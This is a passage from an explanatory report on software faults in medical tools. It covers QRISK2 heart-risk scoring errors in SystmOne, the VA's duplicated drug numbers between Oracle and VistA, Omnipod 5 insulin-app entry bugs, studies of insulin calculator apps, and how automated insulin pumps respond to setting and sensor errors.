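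QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. British doctors and academics built it from general practice records. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* dates it to 2008, when it replaced a version published in 2007 and added ethnic origin, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease as risk factors. The calculator also uses age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, height, weight and family history.

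The score helps doctors decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends offering one to people whose risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes are ineffective or unsuitable. Until 2014 the threshold was 20%.

General practitioners (GPs) could use QRISK2 on a public website or inside their record system. About 2,600 practices used SystmOne, a record system made by TPP. In April 2016, TPP found mapping errors in SystmOne's built-in calculator and reported them. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports that the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), heard of the problem on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May. The MHRA told GPs to use the website instead of the built-in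 calculator, and on 9 June it announced that TPP had fixed the fault.

In *QRISK2 review process*, NHS England's letter to practices, David Geddes explained that scores could have been wrong since 2009, but only when the calculator filled in its fields from the patient's record or when a practice used the scores to search its records for patients. If a doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details, the score was right, because the typed answers did not pass through the faulty table.

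TPP gave two causes, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and TPP then made errors translating Read 2, the coding system QRISK2 used, into CTV3, the one SystmOne used. The first would put part of the blame on ClinRisk, which developed the calculator. The website's correct results don't show whether the tool was missing codes, because people type their answers into the website and it needs no codes from a record.

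### A patient on the wrong side of 10%

The MHRA's statements do not name the conditions that the table got wrong, so consider an invented patient, a 58-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Suppose her other details give her a ten-year risk of 8.2%, and arthritis multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes by 1.4. Her chance of avoiding both for ten years would be 91.8% without the arthritis. In a model of this type, the multiplier becomes a power of that figure:

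risk = 1 − 0.918^1.4 = 11.3%

Her doctor should therefore discuss a statin with her. But if the table has no row for her arthritis code, the screen shows 8.2%. That looks reasonable for a woman of her age, so the doctor has no reason to raise the subject.

For most patients, the same missing code would make no difference to treatment. It would matter only if the faulty score were between about 7.1% and 10%, because multiplying it by 1.4 would then raise it to at least 10%, the threshold for a statin. A faulty score of 3% would be corrected to 4.2%, still well below the threshold, and a patient with a faulty score of 12% would already qualify.

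The woman's error wouldn't have mattered before 2014 either, because both 8.2% and 11.3% are below the old threshold of 20%. It became potentially harmful when NICE lowered the threshold, though the software hadn't changed. The 20% threshold still mattered for people with mildly raised blood pressure, because NICE advised doctors to offer them blood-pressure drugs above that level of risk.

### Seven years without anyone noticing

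Geddes reported that in tests the average gap between old and recalculated scores was relatively small. The errors also went in both directions, so scores that were too high partly cancelled out scores that were too low in any average a practice might have monitored.

Even a correctly programmed QRISK2 is imprecise. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compared its scores with risks estimated from a large British database of GP records. QRISK2's scores were 3.2 percentage points too low for 1998–2001 and 2.2 points too high for 2006–2010. The invented woman's error of 3.1 points would be hard to detect among differences of that size.

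When a test result is missing, QRISK2 substitutes the value it predicts from the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, as *Cardiometabolic health, prescribed antipsychotics and health-related quality of life* describes. This is useful in a busy clinic, but it means that a score calculated from incomplete data still looks ordinary.

The error was also hard to detect from patients' health. Out of 100 people with a true risk of 11.3%, about 89 will have no heart attack or stroke in ten years, even without treatment. When one of the other 11 has one, the doctor has little reason to suspect the software, just as doctors in Stoke had little reason to suspect an error when an underdosed patient's cancer returned.

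Researchers had validated QRISK2 on several independent groups of patients, but those studies tested the formula, not SystmOne's translation table. A GP could have compared the built-in calculator with the website in a few minutes, but one comparison would probably have shown no difference, because most patients didn't have a badly mapped code. Finding the fault reliably would have required testing the calculator on made-up patients who had known correct scores and together covered every code in the table.

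### 260,000 patients and a "low" risk

TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000. The MHRA (2016) had said that only "a limited number" were potentially affected and that the risk to patients was low. The two statements describe different things, though they seem to contradict each other.

The larger figure, 260,000, seems to come from multiplying 2,600 practices by 100 patients each. NHS England told Pulse, a news site for GPs, that an average practice would need to review up to 100 patients. The figure is therefore an estimate of how many records needed review, not how many scores were wrong. Geddes described reports that picked out patients whose scores crossed a treatment threshold when recalculated, along with some who needed a statin whatever their score. If the 100 patients per practice came from those reports, they would leave out someone whose score should have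 been 4.2% instead of 3%, and the number of people given a wrong score could be well above 260,000.

The number whose treatment should have been different because of the fault could be much lower. The new scores used each patient's latest details, so some people had crossed a threshold because they were older or had developed another disease. TPP said that the error had pushed only a "handful" across a threshold, but did not make clear whether it meant a handful per practice or in total. In May, Pulse had reported that practices were receiving lists of patients who might need to start or stop statins, with around 20 patients for each GP partner, and those lists went back only to October 2015. Both accounts can be true only if most of the listed patients had crossed a threshold for reasons other than the error.

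The MHRA first used "limited number" in May, before TPP published its count. A hundred patients is a small share of a practice with several thousand, but 260,000 is a large total. "Low" is easier to defend because it refers to the chance of harm. A score that is too low leads to a heart attack only if it falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the patient would have accepted a statin, and the statin would have prevented that heart attack.

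Suppose a statin cuts the rate of heart attacks and strokes by about a quarter. Ten years of treatment would then lower the invented woman's risk from 11.3% to 8.6%. She would probably come to no harm from missing the drug, but if 10,000 people in her position went untreated for ten years, about 270 would have a heart attack or stroke that it would have prevented.

Nobody announced how many people went untreated. The 2016 statements give no count of patients who started or stopped a drug after review, and they confirm no heart attack, stroke or death caused by the fault. Grant Ingrams, a GP representative, told Pulse that patients whose risk was underestimated might have had a stroke, while those whose risk was overestimated might have had side effects from an unnecessary statin. It is hard to prove that the fault caused either harm in any one patient.

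### Scores that nobody could reconstruct

TPP created new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the Health and Social Care Information Centre, and had the calculator externally validated. This made new scores reliable, but GPs still had to deal with up to seven years of decisions based on the old ones.

NHS England asked them to start with patients who were not on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that calls for a statin regardless of score. They were then to move on to those whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, then to people on statins whose score had fallen below 10%, and finally to untreated patients with high blood pressure whose score had risen to 20% or more.

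For patients already taking statins, recalculating the score could not show whether the original had been right, because statins lower cholesterol, which is one of the inputs. If a patient's score had been 12% and was now 8%, the 12% might have been wrong, or it might have been right and the drug might be working. NHS England advised GPs to tell these patients that nobody knew what their untreated score would be. The patient could stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a new score every year.

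The review used current inputs instead of the original ones, so it could show what treatment a patient needed in 2016 but could not reliably show what the fault had done in 2010.

GPs also had to tell every patient who had received a "clinically significant" wrong score what had happened, how it affected their care and what they could do. Some of these conversations could wait until the next visit. If a patient had moved to a practice with a different record system, the Information Centre would trace them and send both scores to the new practice. TPP expected little work, since staff could review most records without contacting the patient. Ingrams disagreed, because a GP who would have decided differently with the right score would have to discuss it with the patient. NHS England and TPP agreed to measure the workload at a sample of practices and consider compensation.

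### One number for two drugs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals and clinics, had a similar problem with its drug records. In October 2020 it began replacing its record system, VistA, with one from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022 and renamed Oracle Health. By 2023 five sites used the new system and 166 medical centres still used VistA. Veterans can get care at any of them, so the two systems have to exchange information about drugs and allergies.

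The fullest account of what went wrong is the VA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024). Every drug in VA has a unique identification number, which should travel as follows:

1. A doctor at one of the five new sites prescribes a drug, and the Oracle system records its number.
2. The Oracle system sends the number to a shared database, the Health Data Repository.
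3. The veteran later visits a VistA site, where a doctor orders another drug.
4. VistA retrieves the stored numbers and checks whether the new drug duplicates an existing one, interacts dangerously with it or could trigger a recorded allergy.

The fault was in the second step. VA's mail-order pharmacy fills about 80% of VA outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed two or more prescriptions together for a patient at a new site, an error in Oracle's code could give different drugs the same number as the data was sent to the repository. The patients received the right medicines in the post, and their records in the Oracle system were correct, but VistA relied on the repository's copy, which was wrong.

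Suppose a veteran takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and a harmless laxative, and the repository stores the laxative's number for both. A doctor at a VistA site then orders ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin. VistA compares ibuprofen with the laxative twice and shows no warning. Its interaction rule for warfarin and ibuprofen is correct, but it never applies the rule. If the repository had instead stored warfarin's number for both drugs, VistA could show a warning about warfarin for a patient who now took only the laxative.

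A false warning exposed the fault on 31 March 2023, when VistA warned a doctor about an interaction between a new drug and one prescribed at an Oracle site. Staff saw that the two drugs did not interact, and VA specialists traced the error to the duplicated numbers the same day. If a warning had been missing instead, they would have had nothing to investigate. The fault could have affected patients from 24 October 2020, when the first site switched systems. Oracle installed a patch on 7 April 2023.

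While looking into the fault, VA also found that some drug and allergy entries sent to the repository were missing, duplicated or wrong. Allergy warnings could fail to appear or appear for the wrong drug, and a medicine a doctor had stopped could still look active.

### How many veterans were at risk

The Inspector General's figures describe groups that are easy to confuse:

| Group | Number of veterans |
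|---|---|
| Had a drug prescribed or an allergy recorded at a new site | About 250,000 |
| Had wrong drug numbers left in the repository after the patch | About 120,000 |
| Of those 120,000, had also received care and prescriptions at VistA sites | About 67,000 |
| Missed a warning or got a false one | Unknown |
| Came to harm | Unknown |

The 250,000 is an upper limit on exposure up to September 2023. VA could not determine whose data the various errors had corrupted, so it counted everyone who might be at risk: about 190,000 people with a prescription from a new site, plus 126,000 with a recorded allergy, minus the 68,000 in both groups. These veterans were at risk only if they went to a VistA site. The 67,000 is a better estimate of the people whom the duplicated numbers could have harmed, but a wrong number could harm them only if it changed the result of a check.

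Public discussion blurred these distinctions. Matt Rosendale, who chaired a congressional hearing on the problem in February 2024, said that 250,000 veterans "have been having these problems". The Inspector General's report is also inconsistent about the 250,000. Its main text describes them as patients who would be at risk if they received care at a VistA site, but its conclusion describes them as patients who had received care at one.

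The report describes one case in detail. In spring 2023 a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder and a brain injury entered a residential treatment programme at a VistA site. The injury had left the patient unable to produce enough cortisol, an essential hormone, so they needed daily prednisone to replace it. The latest prescription, written about a month earlier at a new site, did not appear in the data that the VistA pharmacist used. A nurse practitioner went through the medicines with the patient, who could not explain what some of them were for, and left prednisone off the admission orders. She also overrode a false interaction warning that VistA showed for another drug. On the fifth day the patient became agitated, felt faint and told a nurse about needing prednisone for life. An emergency department supplied it, and the patient returned that evening.

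The missing prescription was only one cause. Staff could have found it in a separate read-only viewer, and they did not include the patient's spouse, who helped with medicines, in the pharmacist's review.

Neil Evans, who led VA's records programme, told the same hearing that VA had "not found an instance of harm" from the drug-interaction problem, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (2025). The prednisone case doesn't contradict this, since it involved a missing prescription rather than a missed interaction. But Evans's statement is weak evidence of safety, because the Inspector General had found that in December 2023 VA still had no comprehensive plan to review the care of veterans who had visited both kinds of site.

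### Tests that stopped at the repository

Oracle tested the connection before use, following a plan from VA's records office. The plan concentrated on whether data got from the Oracle system to the repository, and didn't check whether the data were still accurate when a VistA user retrieved them. A message with the wrong drug number can still arrive on time and in the right format, so it would pass a test of delivery.

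An end-to-end test would have involved sending two prescriptions together through the mail-order pharmacy for a fictitious patient at a new site, then ordering a conflicting drug in VistA and checking for the warning. The test would have needed two prescriptions because one alone would not have triggered the fault. David Case, the deputy inspector general, told Congress that testing had to cover the whole process.

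Mike Sicilia, an Oracle executive vice president, said he was not sure why testing had missed the error. He called the tests rigorous but heavily manual and said Oracle had since improved them. Asked whether VA should pay to fix what Oracle broke, he replied, "I am not sure that we broke anything here," and pointed to the complexity of connecting many systems. That complexity was real, but the Inspector General traced the duplicated numbers to Oracle's code, which Oracle patched within a week. VA shares responsibility for the inadequate test plan.

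### The wrong data after the patch

The patch gave new prescriptions the right numbers but left the old entries in the repository unchanged, so VistA continued to check new drugs against wrong entries for about 120,000 patients. Fixing a program doesn't fix the data it has already produced. Those data need a separate repair, and then someone has to look for decisions that doctors made using them. Repairing the repository would not cancel any dangerous prescription that a doctor had written after VistA failed to show a warning.

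VA asked Oracle to resend correct data but withdrew the request in November 2023. Its pharmacy council decided to wait for the faulty prescriptions to expire, which would happen by 7 April 2024 because VA prescriptions last at most a year. VA also began marking old entries inactive so that VistA would stop using them, and expected to finish in August 2024. Waiting avoided the risk that a large data transfer would introduce new errors, but it left known errors in a safety system for a year or more after their discovery.

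Sicilia, however, testified that Oracle had delivered ten data files between May and November 2023 to correct the repository. Case said that, as far as he knew, the wrong data were still there. Two weeks after the hearing, VA's deputy secretary confirmed in a written reply to the Inspector General that the repository still held incorrect numbers from before the patch. Oracle's files may have corrected other errors.

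In the meantime, VA told doctors at VistA sites to check drugs by hand for any patient who had been to a new site. They had to find the patient's medicines in the separate viewer and look up each possible interaction in a drug reference. Adding a drug for a veteran already on 15 meant checking 15 pairs, and a VA leader told inspectors that patients on 10 to 20 or more drugs were common. VA replied that it had offered an optional on-screen reminder and that every site had acknowledged its safety notice, though an acknowledgement does not show that doctors did the checks.

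### What VA told the patients

VA policy requires the department to tell patients about events that may have harmed them, even if nobody has confirmed an injury. In June 2023 a VA review team recommended writing to everyone who had received a prescription through a new site. Its draft letter mentioned "some issues" with how the record systems communicate but did not explain that safety checks might fail. The letter asked veterans to bring their medicines to appointments in the original containers.

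The team specified that the letter was a general safety message, not a formal disclosure. One VA leader told the inspectors that avoiding the word "disclosure" let the department limit the number of recipients and avoid notifying Congress and the media. The team circulated the plan in August, still marked as a draft, with no date and nobody responsible for sending the letter. When the inspectors asked in late October, a leader at the Columbus site said staff had done nothing because they didn't know the plan was final.

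Even a vague letter would have had some value, because a doctor who sees the medicine bottles can spot a drug that the computer has misidentified. But veterans who knew that the automatic checks might be wrong would have had a much better reason to bring their bottles and to ask about interactions and allergies.

VA accepted all nine of the Inspector General's recommendations in early 2024 and promised to reach patients by text and email as well as post. The Inspector General has since closed all nine as implemented. The recommendation on notifying patients closed on 7 November 2024, more than 19 months after VA discovered the fault. The one on correcting the data closed in February 2025, the one on reviewing possible harm in May, and the last two, on other pharmacy problems, in August. The closure list has no figure for veterans harmed.

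## An insulin dose calculator that lost the decimal point

The VA's faulty drug checks relied on a database that patients never see. With an insulin calculator, the patient usually types in the numbers, reads the answer and takes the dose within minutes. No pharmacist or nurse checks the dose first.

Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. They need a small background supply all day, plus boluses, which are single doses for a meal or to bring down high glucose.

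### Why insulin leaves little room for error

The right insulin dose varies so much between people that there is no standard dose to compare a calculator's answer with. Insulet, the Massachusetts company that makes the Omnipod 5 pump, allows settings in which one unit of insulin covers anywhere from 1 to 150 grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 1 to 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Few people are near either extreme, but a unit that hardly affects a large adult can be dangerous for a toddler.

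Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, which doctors usually define as glucose below 70 mg/dL. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 User guide*, untreated hypoglycaemia can lead to seizure, loss of consciousness or death. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015) note in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose* that overdoses are rarely fatal. Patients who are awake can usually feel the symptoms and eat something sugary. But someone asleep may not wake, and a small child may be unable to explain what is wrong.

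Insulin can't be removed once it is under the skin, and it keeps working for hours. Insulet's default setting is four hours. A patient who has taken too much can only take glucose to match the extra insulin. For someone who needs one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate, one extra unit requires 10 grams of sugar, or two to three glucose tablets, while 20 extra units require 200 grams, or nearly two litres of cola. Deliberately taking too little insulin isn't safe either, because it can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

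### The bolus formula, and one wrong number in it

Most calculators use some version of this formula:

bolus = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is how far one unit should lower the patient's glucose. The last term subtracts insulin from earlier doses that hasn't acted yet, so that the patient doesn't correct the same high glucose twice.

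Suppose a woman is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. One unit covers 10 grams for her and lowers her glucose by 45 mg/dL. Her glucose is 200, her target is 110, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active:

60 ÷ 10 + (200 − 110) ÷ 45 − 1 = 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units

If the software wrongly uses 30 as her correction factor, the middle term becomes 3 and the bolus becomes 8 units. The extra unit lowers her glucose by another 45 mg/dL, so she should end up near 65, which counts as hypoglycaemia, instead of 110. A miscalibrated dosing model can make this error even when its formula and arithmetic are right, and 8 units looks as reasonable as 7.

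Such an error could come from a single constant. *Mobile App for Assisting Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* (Mohamed-Jawad, Mikhael and Alidrisi, 2026) describes an Iraqi calculator that derives the correction factor from the patient's total daily insulin. For patients on insulin analogues, which are modified forms of the hormone, it divides 1,800 by the daily total. Someone who takes 40 units a day gets a factor of 45. If a programmer had typed 1,200 as the default, that person's factor would be 30, and every user's correction dose would be 50% too large.

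Everyone who started a meal with glucose above target would then take too much insulin, and would end up below target by half the distance they had started above it. The harm would depend on each person's margin:

| Glucose before the meal | Target | Expected glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 110 | 95 |
| 200 | 110 | 65 |
| 200 | 150 | 125 |
| 290 | 110 | 20 |

A user who started at 140 would notice nothing, but one who started at 290 could die. A doctor who saw repeated lows in one patient might raise that patient's correction factor by hand. This would fix the patient's doses but leave the constant wrong for everyone else. Staff at Épinal made a similar mistake when they adjusted their detectors to agree with a faulty program.

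### From 0.2 units to 2, or 20

The Omnipod 5 system delivers insulin through the Pod, a small pump that sticks to the skin and takes commands from a phone app or Insulet's handheld controller. A worn sensor called a continuous glucose monitor estimates glucose every few minutes and sends its readings to the Pod, which adjusts the background insulin automatically. For a bolus, the user still has to enter the carbohydrate and glucose, tap CONFIRM, review the entries and tap START, according to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Quick Start Guide*.

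The app shows its suggested dose in a Total Bolus box, which the user can tap to change the amount. In 2023 the Android app had a fault in that box. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, the app ignored the decimal point if the user typed it first:

| What the user typed | What the app could register | Time to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 units | 8 seconds |
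| .2 | 2 units | 80 seconds |
| .20 | 20 units | 13 minutes |

The delivery times follow from the Pod's speed of 1.5 units a minute. If the app dropped the decimal point, .05 units (the smallest dose the Pod can give) would have become 5 units, which is also a hundred times too much.

People who need less than one unit are often small children, and the Omnipod 5 is for anyone aged two or over. If one unit lowers a child's glucose by 200 mg/dL, getting 2 units instead of 0.2 would be enough to lower it by a further 360 mg/dL, which is probably more than her glucose level to begin with. For the woman in the earlier example, the same mistake would lower it by a further 81 mg/dL. So the fault was most likely to affect the users with the least margin for error.

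Insulet began distributing the faulty versions, 1.1 to 1.2.3, on 20 April 2023. It learned of the problem from users and emailed a warning on 30 November. On 7 December, 231 days after distribution began, it released a corrected version, 1.2.4. After 20 December, the app stopped working for anyone who had not installed the update.

The FDA's public notice gives 7 November as the start of the recall, but its *Class 1 Device Recall Omnipod 5 App* (2024) gives 30 November. If the earlier date is right, users waited more than three weeks for a warning. The warning's most useful advice was to type a zero before the decimal point, which users could have done without new software.

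The recall record lists 27,000 users in the United States, Germany and Britain, while the public notice lists 28,919 devices in the United States alone. Insulet's American controllers ran an older version without the fault. The British controllers had the fault, and *Alert Omnipod 5 insulin system raises dosage concerns* (2023) gave 14 December as the date for their update.

About 27,000 people were therefore exposed. The number who saw a wrong dose on the screen, or took one, is unknown. The FDA lists two reported injuries and no reported deaths. It classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category, and posted the record on 4 January 2024, four weeks after Insulet released the correction.

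### Two more entry faults, on iPhones

The FDA cleared an iPhone version of the app in October 2023 (Fierce Biotech, 2024), a month before Insulet warned Android users. The iPhone app had its own entry faults.

Many countries write 0,1 where Americans write 0.1. The app did not recognise the comma if a user's phone was set to one of those countries' number formats, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025). A dose of 0.1 units could become 1 unit. People had downloaded the app 122,823 times, but only about 80,000 were actively using it. It was available only in the United States, so probably few users had chosen a format with a comma. Insulet told users on 23 May 2025 to keep their phones on American settings until it could send out an update.

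In another record under the same title, the FDA describes a fault that Insulet announced around 11 September 2025. If a user tapped a number while holding a finger on an entry field to magnify it, the app entered the digit twice, so 1 unit would become 11. The record covers 174,013 units of the app. People who magnify the screen may have poor eyesight, which would make them less likely to notice the extra digit.

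The doubled digit could also get into the carbohydrate ratio, which the app saves and reuses at every meal. If 8 grams per unit became 88, a 60-gram meal would get 0.7 units instead of 7.5. The FDA mentions only the risk of too much insulin, but this mistake would give too little at each meal until someone checked the setting.

The FDA put both iPhone recalls in Class II, although either fault could multiply a dose by ten or more. It does not explain in its records why it classified the Android recall differently. One likely reason is that the class depends partly on the probability of serious harm, and both iPhone faults occurred in rarer circumstances than the Android fault.

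### Why so few people were hurt

Only two injuries were reported, even though the fault could multiply a dose by 10 or 100. One reason is that it occurred only when a user entered a dose of less than one unit by hand and left out the zero before the decimal point. Most adults need several units for a meal, so many users may never have typed such an entry.

Users could also spot the error, because someone who has just typed .2 knows that 2 is wrong, whereas doctors using the faulty heart-risk calculator couldn't tell from the screen what the score should have been. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023) lists the Total Bolus box, the Confirm Bolus screen and the screen shown during delivery as places to check the dose. Even after pressing START, a user could cancel whatever the Pod had not yet delivered.

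Three checks protect less than they seem to, because someone who skims one screen when she is tired or in a hurry will probably skim the next as well. If one person in ten missed the wrong number on each screen, one in a thousand would miss it on all three only if the misses were independent. A person who takes five boluses a day goes through these screens about 1,800 times a year, and the number is nearly always right. Huckvale and colleagues point out that people often use calculators at meals with other people, when they may pay less attention to the result.

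The Pod may have partly offset some of the overdoses, because in automated mode it can pause background insulin when it predicts low glucose. For an adult who gets 0.8 units an hour, a two-hour pause would withhold 1.6 units, nearly as much as the 1.8 extra units in a dose of 2 instead of 0.2. But the pause would act more slowly than the bolus, so glucose could still fall too low first. A small child gets too little background insulin for a pause to help much, and no pause could offset 20 units.

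The reports probably also miss milder cases. Low glucose is common in type 1 diabetes, so someone who drank juice and recovered might assume they had misjudged the carbohydrates in a meal and never check the dose.

Insulet told users that the app was safe to keep using because the system always delivers the amount they confirm. That was true, but it left users to catch any wrong dose before confirming it, when the software had stopped recording what they typed. The FDA gives the cause as "software design".

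### What a ceiling or a better test would have caught

Insulet's *Bolus Settings Quick Glance Guide* lists a Maximum Bolus among the settings that users can change, and the Pod has its own limit of 30 units. If the app compared the misread number with the user's maximum, a maximum of 10 units would have stopped a dose of 20 but not a dose of 2. The woman in the example needs 7 units for an ordinary meal, so a maximum low enough to stop a mistaken dose of 2 would also block her mealtime dose. For a child who never takes more than 1.5 units, a maximum of 1.5 would have stopped both mistaken doses. The setting therefore works best for the small children whom this fault was most likely to harm, as long as parents remember to raise the maximum as their children grow.

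Comparing the entry with the calculator's own suggestion would catch more. If the app suggests 0.4 units and the user's change registers as 2, the software can warn that this is five times the suggestion and prompt the user to confirm it. But this adds another warning, and people who often override the suggestion would soon learn to dismiss it. The comparison also can't help when the user enters a bolus without requesting a suggestion.

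Testing before release would have been better than either, and it needn't have taken long. The Pod delivers insulin in steps of 0.05 units, so there are only 19 possible doses below one unit. A tester could have typed each dose with and without the leading zero, using a point and then a comma, and checked that the screen showed the number typed. On a phone set to accept commas, these 76 entries would have exposed both the iPhone and Android faults. Insulet could also have run the same entries through the older controller software, which handled them correctly, and looked for differences.

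The doubled digit would have been harder to find because it appeared only when someone used the phone's magnifier while typing. Testers would have had to try accessibility features as well as unusual numbers. The app already uses scroll wheels for some entries, and a wheel that offers only permitted doses cannot lose a decimal point or repeat a digit. But a wheel is slower than a keypad, and a user can still select the wrong number.

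### What studies of insulin calculator apps have found

Insulet's app had been through FDA review, but the apps that Huckvale and colleagues examined apparently had not. In August 2013 they searched the British app stores and found 46 insulin calculators in English. By October 2014 people had downloaded the Android ones at least 105,000 times. At least two reviewers tested each app independently with simulated data, including missing and extreme values.

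Of the 46 apps, 42 (91%) did not check that all the numbers users entered were plausible, and some accepted negative values. Twenty-seven still calculated a dose when a value was missing. Thirteen treated a missing glucose reading as zero, which would cut the woman's 7 units to 2.6. Another six did not reduce the meal dose when glucose was already below target. Thirty-one apps (67%) could show an inappropriate dose even when the user had entered everything correctly, and only one app had no problems.

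But 18 of the 21 apps whose formulas the researchers obtained gave the expected result when the inputs were complete and within a normal range. Problems usually came from missing, unusual or ambiguous inputs, as they did with the Omnipod.

Some apps divided the carbohydrate by a ratio in grams per unit, others multiplied it by a ratio in units per gram, and half did not make clear which they expected. If the woman entered her ratio of 10 in an app that multiplied, it would recommend 600 units for a 60-gram meal instead of 6. Only two apps capped the dose. Huckvale and colleagues advised clinicians to agree on a maximum dose with each patient who kept using such an app, and to tell the patient to ignore any recommendation above it.

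By the end of the study, developers had updated 18 of the 41 apps still on sale but had fixed only one of the known problems. Many of the developers who replied described their app as a personal project, often for a relative or friend with diabetes. The researchers tested only the software and had no evidence that the faults had injured anyone.

In a later survey for *Characterization of Apps and Other e-Tools for Medication Use*, about a fifth of the people with diabetes who used apps had problems with the calculations, or doubts about them, at least sometimes. Some checked several sources to manage the risk. *Review of mobile applications for optimizing the follow-up care of patients* found that most insulin calculators had not been through clinical trials. But without a calculator, many patients have to do the arithmetic in their heads several times a day, and Huckvale and colleagues cite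 studies in which pump users controlled their glucose better with one.

The Iraqi calculator, which reached the app stores in August 2025, has several checks that most of the 2013 apps lacked. It accepts glucose readings only between 70 and 500 mg/dL, and for lower readings it displays advice to take 15 grams of carbohydrate and test again after 15 minutes. These limits catch impossible entries but miss plausible mistakes. If the woman in the example typed 210 instead of 120, the app would accept it and add two units to her dose.

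The app's published formula also doesn't account for insulin still active from an earlier dose. It would recommend 8 units for her instead of 7 and leave her near 65 mg/dL, as the wrong correction factor did. The omission matters only if she eats again within a few hours, before the previous dose has worn off.

Mohamed-Jawad and colleagues tested the app with ten patients and ten health professionals for 10 to 14 days. Nine of the patients agreed that it reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia, but the researchers did not objectively measure the app's benefits, and they call for a larger trial.

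*AIDCare* describes a proof-of-concept calculator that subtracts active insulin and never recommends more than a set maximum. Clinicians enter and lock the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor, which stops patients from changing them by accident but would also lock in a clinician's typing error.

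## Automated insulin pumps that misread glucose or stopped delivery

Automated insulin delivery combines a continuous glucose monitor, a pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose every few minutes, even while the wearer is asleep. People who use an insulin calculator can read the dose before they take it, but an automated system delivers much of the day's insulin without giving the wearer that chance.

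Tandem Diabetes Care, a San Diego company, sells two such pumps, the t:slim X2 and the smaller Mobi. Its chief executive, John Sheridan, says in Benzinga's *Tandem Diabetes Care Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that half a million people worldwide benefit from the company's technology. Between 2024 and 2026, Tandem recalled its pumps or their software for several faults that could cause the pumps to deliver too much insulin, too little or none.

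### How the control loop works

Tandem's control software is called Control-IQ, or Control-IQ+ in its newer form. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID*, and adjusts insulin every five minutes, according to another announcement from Tandem Diabetes Care. One cycle works roughly like this:

1. The sensor estimates the wearer's glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
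2. The software uses the latest readings to predict where glucose is heading.
3. If the prediction is too high, the software increases the background insulin. If it is too low, the software reduces or pauses it. Tandem's software can also deliver a correction bolus without asking the wearer.
4. The software keeps the change within limits. The lowest possible rate is zero.
5. The pump delivers the insulin, and the next reading starts a new cycle.

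An automated pump that adjusts insulin every five minutes does so 288 times a day. The wearer is still supposed to enter each meal, because insulin works too slowly for the software to wait until glucose has risen.

### A wrong setting and a wrong sensor

Repeating the cycle allows the pump to make up for some mistakes. Suppose a woman needs exactly 1 unit of background insulin an hour to keep her glucose steady, and her target is 110 mg/dL. A very simple control rule would be

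insulin per hour = background setting + 0.01 × (reading − 110)

Suppose her doctor has set the background rate at 1.2 units by mistake. If one unit lowers her glucose by 45 mg/dL, the extra 0.2 units would lower it by 9 mg/dL an hour. Without feedback, her glucose could fall from 110 to 38 over eight hours of sleep. A pump with feedback delivers less as her readings fall. At a reading of 90, the rule subtracts 0.2 units, so she gets the 1 unit she needs and her glucose stays there, which is 20 below target but not dangerous.

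Suppose instead that the setting is right but the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high. When her glucose is 110, the sensor shows 160 and the pump delivers an extra half unit an hour. Her glucose falls to 60, which the sensor shows as 110, and the pump keeps it there.

Setting the insulin delivered equal to the insulin she needs gives a formula for both cases:

true glucose = 110 + (insulin needed − background setting) ÷ 0.01 − sensor error

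| Mistake | What the sensor shows | True glucose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 110 |
| Background setting 20% too high | 90 | 90 |
| Sensor reads 50 too high | 110 | 60 |
| Sensor reads 50 too low | 110 | 160 |
| Setting 20% too high and sensor 50 too high | 90 | 40 |

A more responsive rule, with 0.02 in place of 0.01, would halve the error from the wrong setting, leaving her at 100, but would not change the error from the sensor. Real control software is much more elaborate and has to allow for the delay before insulin acts, but it still relies on the sensor to measure glucose.

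The low-glucose alarm relies on the same sensor as the pump. If the alarm is set to go off at 70 mg/dL and the sensor reads 50 mg/dL too high, a patient's true glucose would have to fall to 20 mg/dL before the alarm sounded. Meanwhile, her records would show excellent control. To find the error, she would need a measurement that doesn't depend on the sensor, such as a finger-prick blood test.

A sensor that reads too low causes the opposite problem. In November 2025 Abbott issued a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre sensors because they gave falsely low readings. The fault was in the hardware, but it leads to a dosing error when someone acts on the reading. A person might eat sugar to treat a low that isn't there, or skip insulin they need. A pump that took its readings from such a sensor would hold back insulin. If the sensor showed 60 mg/dL all night, the pump could deliver almost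 none without detecting a fault in itself.

### An app that drained the pump's battery

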